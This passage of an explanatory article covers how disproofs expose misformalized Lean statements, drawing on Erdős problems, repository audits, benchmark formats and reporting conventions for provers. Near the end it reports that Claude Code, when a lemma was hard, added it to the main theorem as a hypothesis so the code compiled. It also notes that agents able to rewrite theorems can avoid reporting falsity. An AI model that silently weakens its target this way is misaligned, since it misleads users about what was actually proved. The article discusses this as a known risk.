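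Losing a fifth of the good statements is acceptable for a training set if statements are easy to produce. It is a bigger problem for a small benchmark, and the error rates can be much worse on advanced material. The judge rejected 78 of the graduate-level statements, but only 40 of those were unfaithful. Counterexamples and other formal evidence flagged just 8 of these statements, 7 of them correctly.

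Disproof therefore works best as a correction to such a judge. Che and colleagues overruled the judge whenever their software had found a counterexample or a contradiction. This changed seven verdicts and improved five of them. The other two concerned the exercise that is false at n = 0. Overall accuracy rose only from 84.5% to 84.7% because the judge had already rejected most of the statements the software could refute.

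### Routine checks in Formal Conjectures

The maintainers of the Formal Conjectures repository combine most of these methods. Besides the human review described earlier, they run AlphaProof on new submissions before accepting them. About 36% of the repository is test lemmas and basic facts about its definitions, nearly all of them fully proved. A disproof of one of these statements can therefore reveal that an open problem relies on a faulty definition.

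AlphaProof and other provers also regularly try to prove and disprove statements across the whole repository, and people inspect the results by hand. According to *Formal Conjectures*, this mostly reveals misformalizations. An unexpected proof of an open problem is as suspicious as an unexpected disproof, because the formal statement may be easier than the real question.

Proofs exposed an ambiguity in two Erdős problems, which originally asked about the "density" of certain sets without saying which kind. AlphaProof Nexus found proofs that used natural density, which is defined only if the share of whole numbers up to N that belong to the set approaches a limit as N grows. The wording now specifies lower density in one problem and upper density in the other. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the agent could still solve both problems after the correction.

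These checks still miss errors. The maintainers audited a fixed set of 100 statements, half of them solved research problems and the rest mostly test lemmas. They found 14 that were unfaithful and describe this as a lower bound:

- Seven had small changes in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals.
- Four were unprovable as written.
- Three were weaker than intended, and at most two of these had a trivial shortcut.

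AlphaProof attempted every statement in the set ten times with 1,000 search simulations and ten times with 16,000. It proved an average of 43.1% of the statements with 1,000 simulations and 48.7% with 16,000, and it didn't disprove any.

The audit shows that a carefully reviewed collection can contain many unfaithful statements even when a strong prover refutes none of its statements. Ten of the 14 probably could not have been disproved, since a valid or weakened problem is normally true. A reviewer could find their faults only by comparing them with the source or perhaps, for the weak ones, by noticing a suspiciously short proof.

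The lack of disproofs is much weaker evidence about how well provers refute false statements. At most four statements were available to refute, and if AlphaProof had a 30% chance of refuting each one, it would have refuted none about 24% of the time. The paper doesn't report how much of each search went to disproof. AlphaProof and human reviewers had also already been checking the repository, so they had probably removed many easily refuted statements. AlphaProof would almost certainly disprove some statements in a fresh batch of machine translations.

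## What does a successful disproof mean for the original problem?

A disproof shows only that the formal statement is false. Jiang, Liang and colleagues emphasize in *From Solvers to Research* (2026) that a checked proof doesn't show that the statement captures the intended problem. Someone still has to compare the disproof with the original problem.

### From a counterexample to a diagnosis

The comparison takes three steps:

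1. Read the counterexample and restate it in ordinary mathematical terms.
2. Ask whether the original problem allows this case.
3. Decide what is wrong. If the source text excludes the case, the translation is at fault. If the text allows the case but its author plainly didn't intend to, the text needs correcting. If the author did intend to include it, the conjecture is false.

The counterexample to the broken division theorem has b = 0. The textbook excludes that case, so the error is in the translation and the exercise is fine. The textbook's claim would be false only if its author had meant to include division by zero and accepted Lean's convention that the result is 0.

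Some disproofs, such as those of existence claims, don't contain a counterexample. The reader then has to identify the hypotheses and definitions the disproof relies on and check them against the source.

It also helps to know whether the formal statement claims more or less than the original. The table applies only if the translation is otherwise faithful.

| Fault in the formal statement | What a proof of it means | What a disproof of it means |
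|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis is missing, so it claims too much | The original is true | The original is false only if some counterexample also meets the missing hypothesis |
| It has an extra hypothesis, so it claims too little | The original is true if the proof doesn't need the extra hypothesis | The original is false |

Both faults have occurred in work on Erdős problems. *Formal Conjectures* describes how Boris Alexeev used Harmonic's prover Aristotle to prove Problem 124 from a formal statement with an unintended extra hypothesis. The proof didn't use that hypothesis, so it also proved the intended statement. On Problem 26, AlphaProof Nexus disproved a weaker variant. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that this is a stronger result than disproving the original claim, because the original implies the variant and so must also be false.

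### When the specification or the source is wrong

Aristotle can also check whether a program meets its formal specification. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports a test on 189 such claims, of which Aristotle proved 160 and refuted 23. It therefore resolved 96.8% of the benchmark, compared with 84.7% if only proofs are counted.

One refuted claim is about a program that picks the k most frequent numbers in a list. The specification requires numbers with equal counts to appear in the order in which they first occur. Aristotle's counterexample is the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] with k = 2. Both 4 and 1 occur twice, so the specification requires [4, 1], but the program apparently returns [1, 4]. Harmonic describes this in one place as a bug in the algorithm and in another as an incorrectly stated specification. Lean can't be used to determine which description is right, because that depends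 on whether the programmer cares about the order of ties.

A clearer case of a faulty source comes from a post on the Xena Project blog, quoted by skybrian. A mathematician formalizing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem asked Claude Fable and ChatGPT to write an exposition of some theory he needed, based on classic papers. He gave the document to Logos, a company demonstrating a formalization tool. Logos reported that it had found an explicit counterexample to one of the document's claims. The mathematician checked and agreed that the document was wrong.

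Textbooks written by people also contain such errors. *Aristotle* reports running its prover on a few chapters of Terence Tao's Lean-based real analysis textbook. The prover found explicit counterexamples to four exercises and proved all the others it attempted. Tao has since posted corrections. Students work from the Lean text, so a false exercise needs correcting there even if the printed book has it right.

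Sometimes the source is too vague for a faithful translation to be a sensible problem. Erdős Problem 978 concerns an irreducible polynomial f of degree k with whole-number coefficients, meaning one that doesn't factor into smaller polynomials of the same kind. It asked whether infinitely many values f(n) are (k − 2)-power-free, which means that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. Here is a polynomial of degree 5 for which the answer is no:

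f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8

The product of five consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 8, so every f(n) is divisible by 2³ and none is 3-power-free. This would not count as a solution to the problem Erdős had in mind. After several attempts to formalize the question, three conditions were added to its wording: k is greater than 3, k is not a power of two, and there is no prime p for which pᵏ⁻² divides every value of f. The last condition excludes the polynomial above.

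In other cases, finding the error requires reading old papers. Problem 918 is to find a graph with ℵ₂ vertices that needs ℵ₂ colors if vertices joined by an edge must have different colors, although every part of it with ℵ₁ vertices needs at most ℵ₀ colors. Here ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the three smallest infinite sizes. A draft formalization required every such part to need exactly ℵ₀ colors. If "part" means any subgraph, no graph can meet that requirement, because one can choose ℵ₁ vertices and leave out all the edges, and the resulting subgraph needs only one color.

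People commenting on the Erdős problems website found a trivial solution for subgraphs of this kind, and AlphaProof found one for subgraphs that keep all their edges. The maintainers of the Formal Conjectures repository established what the question should be only after both solutions were found. A 1968 paper by Erdős and András Hajnal includes the words "at most", but a 1969 paper by Erdős leaves them out, so the translator could have copied the later paper faithfully and still formalized the wrong problem.

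### Errors that a proof reveals

A surprising proof should be compared with the source in the same way. Problem 728 asks, roughly, for numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! while a + b exceeds n by more than a given multiple of log n. The original wording set no upper limit on a + b, so one can take a = b = n. Both products then equal n!·n!, and a + b − n equals n, which exceeds any fixed multiple of log n once n is large. This choice also satisfies the problem's other condition, that a and b are larger than a small fixed fraction of n. A prover that found this would have a valid proof, but its simplicity would show that the wording was missing a condition.

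Problems 125 and 741(i) are stated in terms of "density", and AlphaProof Nexus first settled them under natural density, which some sets don't have. Under that reading, the answer to Problem 125 could be no merely because the set's share of the whole numbers up to N doesn't converge as N grows. The corrected version uses lower density, which always exists, and the answer is still no. A set with positive natural density also has positive lower density, so the new result implies the old one, but not vice versa.

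For Problem 741(i), the answer depends on which type of density is meant. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the agent disproved the exact-density version and proved the upper-density version, while the lower-density version is still open. The Erdős problems website, which Thomas Bloom runs, now marks the problem as solved, but that label reflects a judgment about which question Erdős was asking.

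Such judgments affect how many problems count as solved. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their agent solved nine Erdős problems, and experts on their team checked that each Lean statement was faithful. Adamczewski and Bloom count nine formal statements covering seven problems, and say the agent unambiguously resolved four of those problems. The counts differ because some statements cover only part of a problem, a variant of it or one reading of its wording. Adamczewski and Bloom don't dispute any of the proofs.

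### When the conjecture itself is false

Ben Green's Problem 57, the earlier question about two spaces of functions, took two attempts. AlphaProof Nexus first solved a version with real-valued functions, but Green told the researchers that he had meant complex-valued ones. The counterexample involving the cyclic group of order 3 shows that the answer to the intended version is no. Asking the person who posed a problem is the most reliable way to find out what it means, but it's often impossible. For most of Erdős's problems, the only evidence is what he and others wrote.

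Writing the formal statement before anyone knows the answer is a different safeguard. The Jacobian conjecture is that a polynomial map from complex n-dimensional space to itself has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. This determinant measures how the map stretches volume near each point. On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. The Formal Conjectures repository already contained a Lean statement of the conjecture, and a formal proof confirmed that the counterexample disproves that statement.

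A counterexample like this is much easier to check than to find. The determinant can be computed in a finite number of steps, and two points that the map sends to the same place are enough to rule out an inverse. The Lean statement was written before the example was found, so no one could have shaped it to fit, even by accident. An older statement can still misrepresent the original problem, but other mathematicians can review it relatively easily when the conjecture is famous and has a short definition.

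Even a prewritten statement needs careful reading. The official Navier–Stokes prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, lists four alternatives, A to D. Proving A or B would show that smooth solutions always exist, and proving C or D would show that they can break down. OpenAI proved C and D, and its Lean version uses the repository's statement with only technical changes. But C and D allow an outside force on the fluid, while A and B assume there is none. The result therefore satisfies the prize problem's terms without refuting A or B.

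Timothy Gowers (2026) observes in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all of the most famous problems solved by language models were solved with counterexamples rather than proofs. His examples are the Jacobian conjecture, the unit distance conjecture in geometry, the first construction of a non-sofic group, and a new lower bound in Ramsey theory. If he is right, a system that looked only for proofs would have missed much of the best-known work by language models.

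Gowers adds that models also prove difficult statements. In August 2026, he thought the strongest of these proofs mostly fell short of the strongest counterexamples, but he expected this to change quickly. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* points out that some coverage made him sound dismissive, although he had called the results "extraordinarily impressive".

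Gowers also doubts that logical form explains the pattern. Vinogradov's theorem is that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, this refutes the claim that exceptions occur beyond every number N, and any N with no exceptions beyond it is a counterexample. Yet mathematicians regard the result as a theorem. Gowers thinks an object counts as a counterexample when it disproves something people had good reason to believe. He doubts that many experts strongly believed there were no non-sofic groups, so he prefers to call the non-sofic group an example.

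Gowers suspects that models do best where the right method is to try many fairly standard ideas, as in some searches for examples. A less mechanical method on his list is to look for a counterexample by trying to prove the statement. The attempt may isolate a lemma that the proof would need, and cases where the lemma fails are good places to look for a counterexample. This is a reason to share results between the proof search and the disproof search. Unlike two independent searches, an agent like the one in h1 can use what it found on one side when it switches to the other.

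### Letting "no" be an answer

A disproof counts as a solution only if the task permits it. Some benchmarks of open problems ask for a specific object, such as a graph with certain properties, and a program checks what the model submits. If no such object exists, the task can't be solved. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the organizers of one such benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, estimate that 10–40% of its problems have this defect.

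One benchmark accepts a proof of either the conjecture or its negation. It contains 68 open Erdős problems, and with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other models scored 0%. One problem doesn't fit this format directly because the task is to find the smallest number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same color. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each. Proving one conjecture would disprove the other two, but disproving one would still leave two possible answers.

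The Formal Conjectures repository originally used an answer placeholder for yes-or-no questions. The solver replaces `answer(sorry)` with True or False and proves that the choice is equivalent to the claim. The position of the variables matters, as the earlier claim about x² > x shows:

```lean
theorem sq_gt_self_wrong (x : ℝ) : answer(sorry) ↔ x ^ 2 > x := by
  sorry

theorem sq_gt_self_right : answer(sorry) ↔ ∀ x : ℝ, x ^ 2 > x := by
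  sorry
```

In the first version, x is outside the question, so the same answer must be correct for each x separately. True is wrong at x = 1/2 and False is wrong at x = 2, so neither answer can be proved. In the second version, the question is about all real numbers together, and the answer is False. An early formalization of Problem 274 had the same flaw as the first version, because it placed the group outside a question about whether any group has a certain property.

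The maintainers have since replaced the placeholder with a question attribute, a label attached to the theorem:

```lean
@[question]
theorem sq_gt_self_question : ∀ x : ℝ, x ^ 2 > x := by
  sorry
```

The label marks the truth of the statement as unknown, and a solver may prove either the statement or its negation. If the statement turns out to be false, the maintainers put a "not" in front of it in the repository. This format works better with external checkers such as Comparator, avoids the problem with variables, and suits provers that can write proofs but can't fill in blanks.

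For questions with a numerical answer, a separate definition holds the value and fixes its type. Without a fixed type, a solver could complete "1 / 2 * 2 = ?" with either 0 or 1, because Lean's natural-number division makes 1 / 2 equal to 0. Someone still has to judge whether the answer is meaningful, as with the blanks in Comparator's challenges.

### Discard, repair or report

After a disproof, a prover can discard the statement, repair it or report it. Discarding makes sense for a large training set, where each statement has little value and investigating one would take more work than replacing it. If a mathematician asked about a specific conjecture, the prover should at least report the disproof.

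Automatic repair works well for statements the system itself wrote, such as Goedel-Architect's lemmas, because no user asked for them and repairing them leaves the main theorem unchanged. Chung and colleagues found between one and four disproved lemmas on each affected PutnamBench problem.

Changing the assigned theorem is riskier, because the system may return a correct proof of something the user didn't ask about. The grading instructions for false statements in *Beyond Benchmarks* give a model 2 points if it explicitly calls the statement false or makes clear that its proof applies only to a corrected version. The model gets 1 point if it adds an assumption or proves a nearby statement without mentioning the change.

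*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) shows how much a theorem's statement can change without causing an error. Ilin supervised Claude Code as it formalized a theorem about charged plasma, writing all the Lean code and sending individual lemmas to Aristotle. When a lemma was hard, Claude Code tended to add it to the main theorem as a hypothesis instead of proving it. Within days the theorem had 42 hypotheses, and the code still compiled. The finished version has 12. Ilin adopted the rule that a visible `sorry` is better than an unnecessary hypothesis, because the hypothesis weakens the theorem without any warning.

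Repairing a disproved statement carries the same risk. Adding a hypothesis can always remove a counterexample, but it may also remove cases that matter. Of the 220 submissions in Ilin's project, Aristotle proved 111, disproved 28, returned 66 with gaps and failed on 15. Each disproof required deciding what the lemma should have been, and it would have been easy to decide wrongly, since the main theorem had 42 hypotheses at one point.

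Current tools report false statements in quite different ways:

| Tool | What the user or the calling system receives |
|---|---|
| Aristotle, in Harmonic's example | The original theorem, with a comment inside the proof that the opposite is provable, a command that negates the goal, and the counterexample |
| h1, by Moalla and colleagues | A theorem whose name ends in `.disproof` and which states the negation |
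| The *disprove* tool from Axiom Math | A list of the disproved theorems, with the outcome and the exact negated goal for each theorem |
| *Lean Disprove* | A verdict that separates certified refutations from unconfirmed or missing counterexamples |
| Goedel-Architect, for its own lemmas | A proof of the negation, the counterexample, a diagnosis and a suggested fix |

Aristotle's format makes the counterexample easy to find, but the theorem keeps its old name. In the example about frequent numbers, the name ends in `spec_satisfied`, although the proof shows that the specification is not satisfied. A person or program that reads only the names could mistake the disproof for a proof. The separate name in h1 avoids this confusion.

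Harmonic's example also ends with `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code instead of having the kernel check the calculation. The rules of Formal Conjectures and FrontierMath Erdős both exclude it. Anyone can confirm the result for a list of five numbers by running the program, but a report should still specify which kind of check the disproof passed.

*Maestro* (2026) describes a system in which a separate "falsification judge" decides whether a refutation is valid. The judge reads the Lean statements and proofs, ignoring labels and comments, and is not allowed to repair the proof or suggest a new plan. It certifies a refutation only if there is a compiled proof of the complete negation or a compiled example that faithfully refutes the theorem. Otherwise, it either rules the result inconclusive or overturns the claim because the proposed counterexample is invalid. For example,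 suppose the division theorem had the hypothesis ab = 1. An agent might notice that the hypothesis b ≠ 0 is missing and propose b = 0 as a counterexample, but the judge could reject this because ab = 1 already implies b ≠ 0.

Keeping the judge away from repairs is sensible, because an agent that can rewrite a theorem has an easy way to avoid reporting that it is false. Users will often want a repair as well, since many disproofs come from small omissions and sending every one back for a decision would be tedious. A prover can provide both if it keeps them apart. For the division theorem, a good report would contain:

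- The assigned statement, unchanged and marked as disproved.
- The closed negation, with a proof that the kernel has accepted.
- The counterexample in plain terms: at a = 1 and b = 0, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1.
- A suggested cause, labeled as a guess: the translation may have lost the condition b ≠ 0.
- The repaired theorem under a new name, with its own proof or a clear note that it has none yet.

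Lean can check the proof of the negation and any proof of the repaired theorem. Whether the suggested cause of the error is correct depends on the textbook, so the user has to confirm it before relying on the repair.
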